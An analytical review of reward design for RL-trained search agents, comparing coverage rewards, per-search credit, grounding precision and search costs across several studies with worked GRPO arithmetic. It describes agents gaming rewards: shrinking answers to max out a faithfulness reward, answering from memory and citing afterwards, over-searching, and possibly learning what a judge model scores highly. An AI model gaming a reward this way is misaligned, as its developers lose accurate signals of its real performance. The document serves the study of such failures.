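| B: answers from memory, correct | +0.87 | +0.71 | +0.87 (no query) |
| C: searches, q = 0.33, wrong | −0.87 | −0.93 | −1.44 |
| D: searches, q = 0.67, no answer | −0.87 | −0.78 | −0.58 |

Whole-rollout credit makes answering from memory less attractive than searching, as supporters of coverage rewards intend. Per-search credit doesn't do this directly, because Rollout B has no query to credit or penalise and so keeps its full advantage. Per-search credits also average to zero across the rollouts that searched, so they favour better queries over worse ones without favouring searching over answering from memory. They can still encourage searching indirectly, because an agent that writes better queries gains more from each search.

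The method that doesn't penalise skipping produced the better answers. Outcome-only training averaged an F1 of 51.25 across seven question sets, and the table shows the average for each retrieval signal.

| Signal | Whole-rollout credit | Per-search credit |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

All six retrieval rewards beat outcome-only training. With per-search coverage credit, the gain was 4.81 points on multi-hop questions and 1.23 on single-fact questions, which makes sense because multi-hop questions have more evidence to miss. But answer match with per-search credit achieved almost three-quarters of the overall gain without needing an evidence set. Developers would have to decide whether the remaining 0.83 points justify annotating the evidence.

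The smaller differences may be due to chance. Huang and colleagues report one score for each condition, with no repeated runs to show how much scores vary. With per-search credit, the two kinds of coverage produce scores 1.38 points apart, even though the signals differed in only 4% of the rollouts checked. One changed score can alter the credit for a whole group, so the gap could be real, but it could also be ordinary variation between runs. The researchers also used the seven question sets to make decisions during development, which may have slightly inflated the results.

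The results still weaken one argument against retrieval rewards. Answer match checks for much the same thing as the retrieval bonus that mostly failed in Jin and colleagues' follow-up to Search-R1, yet it helped here under both kinds of credit. Huang and colleagues gave their reward to both right and wrong answers, whereas the earlier bonus went only to wrong ones. The two studies also used different models, training questions and outcome rewards, so the earlier failure may have been specific to that setup.

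### Shuffling the credit

Huang and colleagues tested whether per-search credit helps for some incidental reason, such as making the updates larger. They shuffled the credits among rollouts of the same question at the same search step. This kept the total credit the same, but a query could receive the credit that another query had earned.

Shuffling lowered average F1 from 54.34 to 52.22 for coverage and from 53.51 to 50.39 for answer match, which is below the score for outcome-only training. For coverage, the loss was 3.73 points on multi-hop questions and 0.39 on single-fact questions. This is good evidence that the agent learns from the match between a query and what it found.

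Training with shuffled coverage credit still beat outcome-only training by about a point. The shuffle allowed some queries to keep their own credit. With five rollouts per question, one query per group would do so on average. This or chance may explain the remaining gain.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether retrieval credit helps mainly by breaking ties between answers. When they applied coverage credit only to groups with tied answer scores, F1 was 52.07. When they applied it only to groups with different scores, F1 was 54.02, almost as high as with all groups. This is partly because groups with tied answers often tie on retrieval too. Of the 332 such groups in their sample of early training, only 63 differed in coverage with dependencies.

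### More evidence from almost as many searches

To see how the searching had changed, Huang and colleagues compared the outcome-only agent with the one trained on per-search coverage credit, using 1,200 questions kept out of training.

| Measure | Outcome only | Per-search coverage credit |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | 27.51% | 31.97% |
| Questions with no evidence found | 616 | 551 |
| Questions with all evidence found | 142 | 167 |
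| Searches per question | 2.45 | 2.55 |

Average coverage rose by about 16% in relative terms, while the number of searches rose by only 4%, so the agent seems to have learned to write better queries. The improvement is modest, however, and the agent still found no annotated evidence for 46% of the questions.

The question about Robert Rosenstone comes from this comparison. The outcome-only agent needed three searches, and its queries were short strings of keywords. The coverage-trained agent's first query repeated most of the question, and its second combined his name with Caltech, the answer. Supporters of coverage rewards can point to the better first query, and critics to the second search, which only confirmed what the agent had already read. The example is also unusual. It is one of only three pairs of rollouts in which the coverage-trained agent reached full coverage while the outcome-only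 agent used more searches and didn't reach it.

Of the 1,200 test questions, 507 shared at least some annotated evidence with the training questions. Both agents trained on the same questions, but only one was rewarded for retrieving the annotated passages, so that agent may have learned how to find particular passages as well as how to search in general.

Both agents gave better answers when their coverage was higher, but at the same level of coverage, the coverage-trained agent's answers were not consistently better than the outcome-only agent's. Huang and colleagues infer that coverage training mainly helped the agent find evidence, with less sign that it helped the agent use that evidence better. The comparison is rough because the agents reached each coverage level on different questions. Still, the inference fits the design of the reward, which gives extra credit to the queries and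 leaves the reasoning and the answer to the outcome reward.

### Fewer skipped searches or better ones

The evidence that retrieval rewards improve retrieval is fairly good. It comes from two research groups and two generations of Qwen models, and the shuffling test links the right queries to better answers. The evidence that these rewards reduce answers from memory is much weaker, because neither study isolates such answers.

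In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the outcome-only agent found no evidence for 616 questions, either because it didn't search or because its searches failed. Most were probably failed searches. The agent had four turns and needed one for the answer, so it could search about three times per question if it made one search per turn. To average 2.45 searches, it must then have searched on at least four-fifths of the questions. At most about 220 questions therefore had no search, so on nearly 400 of the 616 the agent searched and found nothing in the evidence set.

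The coverage-trained agent made about 120 more searches in total. Some of these may have gone to questions that the outcome-only agent had answered from memory, which would explain part of the fall from 616 to 551. Better queries on questions that both agents searched would produce the same fall. Whole-rollout credit would be a more natural test of whether agents skip searching, because it does penalise answering from memory, but the comparison of coverage and search counts doesn't include an agent trained that way.

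Counting rollouts without a search would answer only part of the question, because Cheng and colleagues' deletion test suggests that agents often search and then answer without relying on the results. Running that test on agents trained with and without a coverage reward, using questions the model can already answer, would show whether the extra evidence affects the answers.

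## Whether coverage rewards reduce hallucination

An agent that finds more of the evidence has less need to guess, so a coverage reward could reduce both false and unsupported statements. The question-answering studies give some indirect evidence that it reduces false ones. Huang and colleagues' agent gained three points of average F1 when trained with per-search coverage credit, and an agent that is right more often on short factual questions is usually wrong less often. The F1 scores don't show whether unsupported statements became rarer, because a correct answer from memory also gets full marks.

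Stoianov and colleagues ran the most direct test of unsupported statements, using a customer support agent at the company T-Tech. They trained the agent in the same way with and without a reward term for evidence coverage, and measured hallucination both times.

### The support agent and its test

The agent answers questions about a referral programme, such as why a bonus hasn't arrived. It can look up the customer's applications and offers, and search a knowledge base of about 47,000 tokens in twelve files. It then answers in text, asks a clarifying question, hands the customer to a human operator, or sends the conversation back to general routing.

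Stoianov and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on 4,270 past support conversations, half of which depended on a section of the knowledge base. The test set was 500 other conversations, drawn at random from those an older bot had left to a human operator. Each test conversation stops at the customer's last message, and the agent produces one response using the records as they stood at the time.

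GPT-5.5 judges hallucination from the answer, the business rules and everything the agent's tools returned. The hallucination rate counts broken response rules as well as unsupported or distorted claims. If an agent breaks a rule by telling an invited friend the size of the inviter's bonus, that counts as a hallucination even if the figure is correct and appears in the records. A second judge measures intent match, the share of all responses that address what the customer needed.

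### Claim coverage and evidence coverage

The early rewards combined grounding precision (p) with claim coverage (c), the share of the operator's verified claims that the reply reproduces. Claim coverage differs from evidence coverage (q), though the two are easy to confuse. An agent can reach c = 1 from memory without opening the knowledge base, and it can reach q = 1 and still write a useless reply.

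| Reward | Hallucination rate (%) | Intent match (%) | Text answers (% of responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim coverage alone | 76.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| Grounding precision alone | 24.8 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| F1 of the two | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 |

When claim coverage was the whole reward, the agent lost nothing by adding unsupported statements, and the judge flagged 76.7% of its answers. This reward didn't depend on retrieval, so the figure is not a result about retrieval rewards.

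Rewarding grounding precision alone led to fewer hallucinations, but the agent could keep its score high by saying less. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Training on a faithfulness reward with ordinary GRPO raised the reward to 98.9, close to its maximum, while answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and exact match fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The model also copied far more of its text from the passages.

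F1 was meant as a compromise, but it was the reward in the early runs where the agent nearly stopped using the knowledge base. This is slightly surprising, because p counts only evidence the agent retrieved, so stating a rule from memory lowers p. But the same rule can raise c, because an operator's claim counts as verified if the knowledge base or the customer's records support it, whether or not the agent retrieved that support.

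### The retrieval term

Stoianov and colleagues responded by adding a term for evidence coverage:

reward = min(1, F1(p, c) + 0.2 × p × q)

In this example, an operator's reply has four verified claims, two from the customer's records and two from one section of the knowledge base. The table gives the reward for five possible rollouts. The agent reads the customer's records in all five.

| Rollout | p | c | q | No retrieval term | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.4 |
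|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reads the section, states all four claims | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: reads the section, states all four claims and two unsupported ones | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1 |
| C: reads the section, states only the two claims from the records | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1 |
| D: skips the section, states all four claims, two of them from memory | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
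| E: skips the section, states only the two claims from the records | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Without the retrieval term, rollouts C, D and E get the same reward. An agent that recites the rules from memory scores the same as one that leaves them out, and reading the section adds no reward until the agent uses it. With the term weighted at 0.2, reading the section adds reward even before the agent uses it. D and E still get the same reward, so the term discourages answering from memory only by increasing the reward for retrieval.

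The precision factor keeps the agent from earning retrieval credit for an answer that the evidence doesn't support. An agent that reads every relevant section and then writes a wholly unsupported answer would earn 0.2 from a plain coverage reward, but earns nothing from 0.2pq. This guards against part of DeSA's failure, in which answers collapsed when recall was the only reward. The agent also earns nothing for needless lookups, because q is 0 in conversations that don't need the knowledge base.

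With the coverage reward added, the agent retrieved more of the relevant sections, though Stoianov and colleagues don't say how many more. Its hallucination rate fell from 32.5% to 26.7%.

### Fewer bad answers, and fewer good ones

The agent also answered less often. Text answers fell from 81.2% of responses to 70.0%, and intent match fell from 68.3% to 60.2%. Because the hallucination rate is a share of text answers, it helps to count the answers that the judge did not flag, per 100 customer requests:

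without the term: 81.2 × (1 − 0.325) = 54.8

with the term: 70.0 × (1 − 0.267) = 51.3

Flagged answers fell by 7.7 per 100 requests, from 26.4 to 18.7, so the agent was in a sense more reliable. But customers also received 3.5 fewer good answers per 100 requests.

Answering less often doesn't fully explain the improvement, because withholding answers at random would have left the hallucination rate at 32.5%. The agent either withheld mainly the answers it would have got wrong, or improved some answers and withheld others. The totals don't show which. A company might accept fewer answers if a wrong answer costs it more than a handoff. A similar trade-off applies to the agents that Zhang and colleagues rewarded for declining to answer. However, the fall in intent match suggests that some of what the agent did instead of answering was unhelpful.

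Rewarding grounding precision alone, without a retrieval term, did slightly better than F1 with the term on all three measures: 24.8% against 26.7% for hallucination, 61.8% against 60.2% for intent match, and 77.6% against 70.0% for text answers. It left 58.4 unflagged answers per 100 requests. Nobody tried adding the retrieval term to precision alone, but on these figures, rewarding supported statements directly worked at least as well as rewarding retrieval on top of F1.

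### Why a larger weight may have done worse

Doubling the weight of the retrieval term to 0.4 raised the hallucination rate to 30.7%, undoing most of the earlier reduction. Stoianov and colleagues suggest that the cap on the reward may be partly responsible. Since the reward can't exceed 1, an agent that has reached the cap gains nothing by removing its remaining unsupported claims.

With full claim coverage and full retrieval, c and q are both 1. If w is the weight, the agent reaches the cap when

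2p / (1 + p) + w × p = 1

When the retrieval term has weight w = 0.2, an answer can earn the maximum reward if the share of its claims that are supported, p, is at least 0.74. At w = 0.4, the minimum falls to 0.61, so an answer with three unsupported claims out of eight (p = 0.625) can earn the maximum. Without the retrieval term, only an answer whose claims are all supported can earn it.

The larger weight also lets incomplete answers reach the cap. At a weight of 0.2, an answer with perfect precision and full retrieval must still cover two-thirds of the operator's claims to earn the maximum, but at 0.4 it needs to cover only 43%. Rollouts A, B and C therefore all earn 1 in the last column of the table, so the reward does not favor the complete and fully supported answer.

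Smaller reward gaps also matter below the cap. Stoianov and colleagues use a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller difference in reward produces a weaker update. Adding a retrieval term with a weight of 0.2 shrinks the gap between rollouts A and B from 0.20 to 0.07.

The arithmetic makes the explanation plausible, but they offer it only as a possible cause. A direct test would be to train at a weight of 0.4 without the cap, or to count how often rollouts reached the cap. For the larger weight, they also report only the hallucination rate. If that agent still answered 81.2% of requests in text, it would have given 56.3 unflagged answers per 100 requests, more than the agent with the smaller weight, so 0.4 may not have been worse for customers.

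### How the rate reached 8.6%

The deployed agent had a hallucination rate of 8.6%, and most of the improvement came after the retrieval term was added. The last column of this table is calculated the same way as before.

| Change to the reward | Hallucination rate (%) | Intent match (%) | Text answers (%) | Unflagged text answers per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 only | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 | 54.8 |
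| Retrieval term added | 26.7 | 60.2 | 70.0 | 51.3 |
| Penalty for breaking rules added | 17.2 | 59.1 | 79.8 | 66.1 |
| F1 replaced by a formula that favours precision | 12.3 | 60.5 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Rule penalty replaced by weighted checks | 8.1 | 70.5 | 89.3 | 82.1 |
| Penalties for long or malformed output added | 8.6 | 71.5 | 88.9 | 81.3 |

The retrieval term accounts for 5.8 points of the 23.9-point fall in hallucination. The rule penalty, which multiplies the reward by a factor between 0.4 and 1, accounts for 9.5 points. Some of those 9.5 points presumably have little to do with evidence, since the judge counts rule violations as hallucinations.

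The precision-favouring formula replaces F1 with p × (0.3 + 0.7c), where c now also depends on whether the reply addresses the customer's need. It gives a grounded answer some credit even when the answer covers none of the operator's claims. It also raises the precision at which the cap applies. With c and q both at 1, the reward before penalties is 1.2p, which reaches 1 at p = 0.83, compared with 0.74 under F1. The lower hallucination rate is consistent with the cap explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the formula also changes the incentives below the cap.

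The ten weighted checks came from human assessors' comments on 674 of the agent's answers. They covered errors such as giving a misleading explanation for a delayed bonus. Stoianov and colleagues combined them with a penalty for ignoring what the customer wanted. This change improved all three measures at once, which the retrieval term hadn't done.

These contributions depend on the order in which the changes were made. Every later reward kept the retrieval term, so the final reward was never tested without it. The term may have become unnecessary once precision counted for more, or the later changes may have worked only because the agent was already consulting the knowledge base.

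### Giving the agent the right evidence

Stoianov and colleagues tested whether missing evidence was still causing hallucinations in the final agent by replacing its search results with the correct material in 207 conversations that depended on the knowledge base. The hallucination rate went from 8.3% to 8.2%, and intent match didn't improve. They also gave GPT-5.5, acting as the support agent, the entire knowledge base, and its hallucination rate went from 17.5% to 17.1%.

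The judge's reasons for flagging answers support the same conclusion. It flagged 8.0% of the final agent's text answers for distorting the evidence and only 0.8% for relying on outside knowledge. (One answer can receive several flags.) For an agent trained to imitate GPT-5.5's support conversations, the figures were 10.2% and 6.0%. In an invented example of distortion from Stoianov and colleagues, the agent finds a rule that a status will update within 96 hours, but tells the customer that the bonus will arrive within 96 hours. Evidence coverage is complete in that case, so raising the coverage reward would not prevent the mistake.

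This is good evidence that retrieval was no longer the bottleneck, but the test used an agent that had already learned to search. The same test on the early agent, which skipped the knowledge base, would show how much of its 32.5% came from missing evidence. A collection of twelve files is also easy to search. An agent on the open web can miss much more evidence, so better retrieval could matter more there.

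### How reliable the comparison is

The 5.8-point fall could be partly or wholly due to chance. The two hallucination rates come from about 406 and 350 text answers. If these are treated as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6.5 points either way, larger than the fall itself. Both agents faced the same 500 conversations, so a paired analysis might narrow the margin, but variation between training runs would widen it. Stoianov and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor confidence intervals for the reward comparisons. The four-point difference between the two weights is even less certain. The fall from 26.7% to 8.6%, however, is far too large for this kind of sampling error to explain.

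The judge is another source of error. Stoianov and colleagues compared its flags with those of human assessors, counting an answer as bad if at least one assessor objected. By this standard, 83% of the answers the judge flagged were bad, and it flagged 74% of all the bad answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38.

Of the 291 disagreements, 70 arose because the assessors objected to currency symbols that their own software had corrupted, and 40 because the judge correctly identified an omission that the assessors had missed. Adjusting for these cases raises kappa to 0.62. But the judge also missed 103 substantive errors. The audit didn't cover answers that both the judge and the assessors had passed, which may contain further errors, so 0.62 may be too high.

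A judge can miss many errors and still rank two agents correctly if it misses them at similar rates for both. But GPT-5.5, the original judge, also supplied the scores during training, so the final agent could have learned to produce answers that GPT-5.5 in particular scores highly. Three other models rescored the final agent and the imitation-trained one, and all three ranked the final agent as better, although its hallucination rate ranged from 1.5% to 9.5% depending on the judge. The rescoring didn't include the agents trained with and without the retrieval term.

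Stoianov and colleagues also used the same 500 conversations to compare rewards and to shortlist agents, which tends to make the selected agents look better than they are. They later tested the final agent on 500 new conversations, where its rate was 7.1%. In live use, assessors who didn't know which agent they were reviewing found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final agent's answers and 5.0% of the imitation-trained agent's. These checks support the finished system but don't show how much the retrieval term contributed, and the study covers only one model, one language and one referral programme.

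### A medical agent with a reward for relevant results

The nearest comparison elsewhere is *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026). They trained a seven-billion-parameter agent to search medical guidelines, a knowledge graph and research abstracts, then write a list of cited claims and an answer. Their fabrication rate is the share of claims that have no citation or cite something that doesn't support them. This is a cleaner measure of unsupported statements than T-Tech's, which also counts rule-breaking.

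After the agent learned to imitate well-supported examples, its fabrication rate was 16.5%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers then raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 74.6%, but nearly doubled the fabrication rate to 31.8%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agent answering from memory and adding citations afterwards. When they replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones, this agent lost only 5 points of accuracy, compared with 17 for the agent trained on their full reward.

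The full reward has four parts:

- A correct answer earns 1, but only if every claim's own citation supports it.
- The agent earns up to 0.5 for how strongly the citations support the claims, and loses 0.25 if any claim fails.
- It earns up to 0.2 for the share of its searches that return relevant results.
- It loses up to 0.1 for making many searches.

The relevance term is the closest thing here to a coverage reward. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the reward in turn, which gives two estimates of how much the relevance term contributes.

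| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Fabrication rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 74.56 | 31.8 |
| Correct answers, relevance and search penalty | 74.80 | 28.5 |
| Full reward without relevance | 73.42 | 6.5 |
| Full reward without the condition on correct answers | 74.95 | 12.8 |
| Full reward | 75.12 | 4.7 |

Adding relevance and the search penalty to the outcome reward reduced fabrication by 3.3 points. Adding relevance to the other three parts reduced it by 1.8 points. Adding the two support requirements reduced it by 23.8 points, with no loss of accuracy. One model scored support during training and a different one measured fabrication afterwards, so the agent is less likely to have simply learned what one judge model scores highly.

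*Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) also treats the two problems separately. Its reward includes a term for the evidence the agent finds and subtracts a penalty for invented article identifiers or quotations.

The relevance term in MedAgent-R1 is a weak substitute for evidence coverage because it depends only on whether the results resemble the query. An agent can earn it with easy queries that miss most of the evidence it needs. Rewarding coverage of a known evidence set might therefore reduce fabrication further. But it wouldn't prevent the error Chen and colleagues use to introduce the problem, in which an agent recommends the right drug but cites a remembered 38% reduction in cardiovascular events when the trial found 14%. An agent could make that mistake even after retrieving the trial.

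## How much weight a coverage reward should carry

The cap on T-Tech's reward may be one reason a larger retrieval weight did worse there. Even without a cap, a weight can be too small to deter answers from memory or so large that it favours wrong answers.

### Four rollouts

Suppose an agent attempts a question four times, and each combination of right or wrong answer and full or zero coverage occurs once. With EM as the outcome reward and a coverage reward of weight α, the rewards and advantages (using the sample standard deviation) are as follows:

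| Rollout | Reward | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, q = 0 | 1 | +0.87 | +0.63 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Right, q = 1 | 1 + α | +0.87 | +1.05 | +1.22 | +1.16 |
| Wrong, q = 1 | α | −0.87 | −0.63 | 0 | +0.39 |
| Wrong, q = 0 | 0 | −0.87 | −1.05 | −1.22 | −1.16 |

At α = 0.25, a right answer earns 1 from memory and 1.25 with all the evidence, so it always earns more than a wrong answer, which gets 0.25 with all the evidence and 0 with none. At α = 1, a right answer from memory earns the same as a wrong answer that found all the evidence, as it did in Wang and colleagues' equally weighted reward. Above 1, the wrong answer earns more.

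Partial credit for answers lowers this limit. An answer with an F1 of 0.67 and no evidence earns 0.67, while one with an F1 of 0.5 and full coverage earns 0.75 at α = 0.25. The answer with the lower score earns the higher reward whenever α times its advantage in coverage exceeds the difference in answer score.

Even a weight well below 1 can reward searching that makes an agent less accurate. By the break-even rule, an agent trained at α = 0.25 earns more reward by searching for half the evidence, even if that makes it 12 percentage points less likely to answer correctly.

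The two limits can also conflict. The weight must exceed (m − s)/q to deter answers from memory and stay below 1 to keep right answers scoring above wrong ones. Both are possible only if m − s is smaller than q. If an untrained agent is 20 points less accurate when it searches (m − s = 0.2) and finds only a tenth of the evidence (q = 0.1), the weight would have to exceed 2, so no weight satisfies both conditions.

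### When every answer is right

Now suppose all four rollouts answer correctly, with coverages of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each reward is 1 + αq. The average coverage is 0.375 and its standard deviation is 0.479, so

advantage = α(q − 0.375) / (α × 0.479) = (q − 0.375) / 0.479

The weight α cancels, so the advantages are −0.78, −0.78, +0.26 and +1.31 whether α is 1 or 0.01. Huang and colleagues derive the same result, except when the weight is about as small as the constant that prevents division by zero.

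Under standard GRPO, a small weight doesn't protect against over-search on questions the model already knows, as long as at least one rollout searches and finds something. The size of the weight matters when some answers are better than others, but not when the model always answers correctly. In this example, when every answer is correct, a right answer from memory gets −0.78, which is larger in magnitude than the +0.63 it got in the mixed group at α = 0.25.

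The same arithmetic helps when every answer is wrong, because the rollouts that found more evidence are then reinforced at full strength. This is much of what supporters want from a coverage reward. Adjusting α alone can't preserve this benefit while avoiding over-search.

Coverage alone set the direction of the update in about 8% of the 768 groups that Huang and colleagues sampled early in training, and in about 11% of the 128 groups sampled later. In these groups, every answer got the same score but coverage differed. Early in training, coverage with dependencies differed in 35 of the 183 groups where every answer scored zero, and in 28 of the 149 that tied at a higher score. In the later sample, 77 groups tied, and coverage differed in 14 of them.

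### Changing the normalisation

The weight cancels because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits this division for a reason unrelated to search. When a model gets a question almost always right or almost always wrong, its rewards hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation gives that question extra influence.

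*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) includes a formula for this extra influence when rewards are either 0 or 1. If the model answers a question correctly a fraction x of the time, an improvement on that question counts 1/√(x(1 − x)) times as much as it would without the division. This factor is 2 at x = 0.5, 3.3 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.99.

Without the division, the advantage in a tied group is α(q − average q), so a small weight has a small effect. Stoianov and colleagues trained this way to avoid favouring questions with little variation in reward. Doubling their retrieval weight from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore doubled its effect on the difference in advantage between equally good answers below the cap. Under standard GRPO, doubling the weight would not have changed that difference if the whole group was tied.

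*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the division but applies it to each reward separately. It standardises the answer scores within the group, does the same for the second reward, then applies the weights and adds the results. A final step rescales the whole training batch together. The table shows the three methods on the tied group at α = 0.25, before GDPO's final step. The last row shows the right answer from memory in the earlier mixed group.

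| Rollout | GRPO | No division | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied group, q = 0 (two rollouts) | −0.78 | −0.09 | −0.20 |
| Tied group, q = 0.5 | +0.26 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Tied group, q = 1 | +1.31 | +0.16 | +0.33 |
| Mixed group, right answer, q = 0 | +0.63 | +0.38 | +0.65 |

Both alternatives make the push against a known answer much weaker than the push in favour of it when other rollouts get the question wrong, but neither reverses the push in the tied group. If an agent always answers correctly with or without searching, any positive weight still favours searching, and enough training will probably make the agent search too much. Separate normalisation also ignores the size of differences in coverage, so coverages of 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.1 would give the same advantages as 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.

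Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, does not make equal weights work either. In one example from Liu and colleagues, two rollouts satisfy only the first reward and a third satisfies only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal, and they state that GDPO would give nonzero advantages. The advantages for each reward are nonzero, but with equal weights they cancel for every rollout: +0.58 and −0.58 for each of the first two, and −1.15 and +1.15 for the third. If the first reward is for correctness and the second for evidence coverage, two right answers from memory would still tie with a wrong answer that found the evidence.

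Most of the experimental support for GDPO comes from other tasks. Over five runs of a tool-calling test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO ended with higher scores than GRPO for both correct calls and correct format. GRPO without the division matched the gains in correctness but failed to converge on the format reward, so simply removing the division may have a drawback. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) applies GDPO to a search agent.

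### Shaping that preserves the best strategy

Developers would ideally reward progress towards the evidence without changing which behaviour is best overall. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Their method, potential-based reward shaping, assigns every state a number called its potential, and gives each step an extra reward of

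discount factor × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

The discount factor is the one the task already applies to later rewards, or 1 if later rewards count fully. The extra rewards don't change the optimal policy as long as the potential depends only on the state and has the same value, normally zero, at every ending. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any other kind of extra reward can change the optimal policy in some environment, so only this kind is safe when a developer knows nothing about the environment.

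For a search agent, the state is the question plus everything the agent has done and retrieved so far. Suppose the potential is 0.25 times coverage, with no discounting. On the Burma question, a first search that finds two of the three passages earns 0.17, and a second that finds the last one earns 0.08. Answering ends the episode and drops the potential from 0.25 to zero, so the agent loses 0.25. Its total is 0, the same as for an agent that answers from memory.

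The guarantee depends on that last deduction, though supporters of coverage rewards would find it self-defeating. Without it, the total is 0.25q, which is an ordinary coverage reward. Huang and colleagues call their running coverage score a potential, but they never subtract it at the end, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their reward.

Proper shaping therefore contributes nothing if the program adds up all the rewards in a rollout before comparing that rollout with others. It can help only when training credits individual steps.

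Proper shaping also can't remove a shortcut that is optimal under the outcome reward. If the agent is right 60% of the time from memory and could never do better than 55% by searching, answering from memory remains the best policy after shaping. But if searching gets 55% now and could reach 70% with practice, it is already the best policy, and shaping may help the agent discover it before it stops using the search tool.

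If a shortcut maximises the outcome reward, a coverage reward can deter it only by changing the objective. That makes some distortion unavoidable, and the rules for combining the rewards differ mainly in where it occurs.

### Rules for combining the rewards

Here are the rewards for the same four rollouts under several rules. Every rule with an adjustable retrieval weight uses 0.25.

| Rule | Right, q = 0 | Right, q = 1 | Wrong, q = 1 | Wrong, q = 0 |
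|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the coverage reward | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Multiply it by EM | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward retrieval only when the answer is wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Separate stages: retrieval stage | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate stages: answer stage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding a coverage reward to the correctness reward discourages the agent from answering from memory and provides a training signal even when every answer is wrong. But training can still reinforce a wrong answer because the agent's search covered the evidence, and the added reward encourages the agent to search more than it needs to.

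Multiplying coverage by the answer's quality removes the first danger. With EM, only correct answers earn the coverage reward, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one at any weight. With F1, a partly correct answer earns part of the coverage reward. The drawback is that under EM, a group of rollouts with only wrong answers again provides no signal, however much evidence some of them found. T-Tech's reward multiplies coverage by grounding precision instead, so an answer can earn the credit by staying within its evidence even if it fails to help the customer.

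A large coverage weight can lower overall accuracy even if only correct answers receive the coverage reward, though every correct answer still scores above every wrong one. If coverage is as good in right answers as in wrong ones, the average reward for searching is s(1 + αq), where s is accuracy after searching, α is the weight and q is average coverage. With α = 2 and q = 0.5, an agent that is right 40% of the time after searching gets 0.80 on average, while one that is right 70% of the time from memory gets 0.70. Restricting the reward to correct answers also doesn't reduce over-search, because a group whose answers are all correct gets the same advantages as it would if coverage were simply added to the reward.

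Liu and colleagues provide some evidence for this kind of condition. They found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one whatever the weights. Giving the easier reward only after the model had met a threshold on the harder one worked better than increasing the harder one's weight. They tested this with rewards for mathematical accuracy and response length. For a search agent, finding the evidence may be harder than answering correctly. The same advice would then reverse the condition, so that the model earns the answer reward only after it has found enough evidence.

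Rewarding retrieval only when the answer is wrong, as Jin and colleagues did, has almost the opposite effect. It provides a training signal in groups where every answer is wrong, and it doesn't encourage excessive searching in groups where every answer is correct. But it discourages answering from memory only when the remembered answer is wrong.

Training in separate stages removes the need to choose a weight, because no update combines the two rewards. The developer has to choose when to switch stages instead. DeSA's answers collapsed when its retrieval stage ran too long. Its answer stage also again gives full reward for a correct answer from memory.

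### Charging for searches

A search cost addresses over-search directly. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SE-Search*, charge for searching when the answer is correct and reward it when the answer is wrong. If N is the number of valid queries, the query term is

correct answer: −0.01 × (the larger of 1 and N)

wrong answer: +0.01 × (the smaller of 5 and N)

A query earns a reward only if its length is within set limits and it differs enough from earlier queries, so repeating one earns nothing. The full reward combines this query reward with the answer's F1, a penalty for bad formatting, and 0.1 if the correct answer appears in the notes the agent keeps on its search results. Li and colleagues start from an objective that includes coverage of the expected knowledge, but checking the notes measures that coverage only roughly, because an agent could pass by writing down an answer it remembered.

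The penalty on a correct answer is 0.01 for zero or one search, 0.02 for two and 0.03 for three. It therefore discourages extra searches but gives the agent no reason to skip the first one. Consistent with this, the trained agent averaged close to one search on single-fact questions and about 1.54 on multi-hop ones. During training, its average number of searches fell from 1.53 to 1.32 as accuracy rose from 0.36 to about 0.41.

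Ties amplify even a cost of 0.01, just as they amplify a coverage reward. Suppose four correct rollouts make one, one, two and three valid queries and tie on everything else. Their advantages are +0.78, +0.78, −0.26 and −1.31, the same as in the coverage example but with opposite signs. Li and colleagues fade the query term to zero over 150 training steps, but when rollouts tie on everything else, this has almost no effect until the term is nearly zero.

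When a reward includes both coverage and a search penalty, only their ratio matters in an all-correct group. With α = 0.25, a search that raises coverage by 0.5 adds 0.125 to the reward, far more than a penalty of 0.01 removes, so the penalty deters only searches that find little or nothing. To make an agent answer familiar questions directly, the penalty would have to exceed αq, but a fixed penalty of that size would also cancel the coverage reward on unfamiliar questions. A developer who wants the agent to search only on unfamiliar questions therefore needs a signal of whether the model can answer without searching, such as the memory estimate in Search-G1. SE-Search uses the correctness of the answer instead, which is cruder because a correct answer may have depended on the search.

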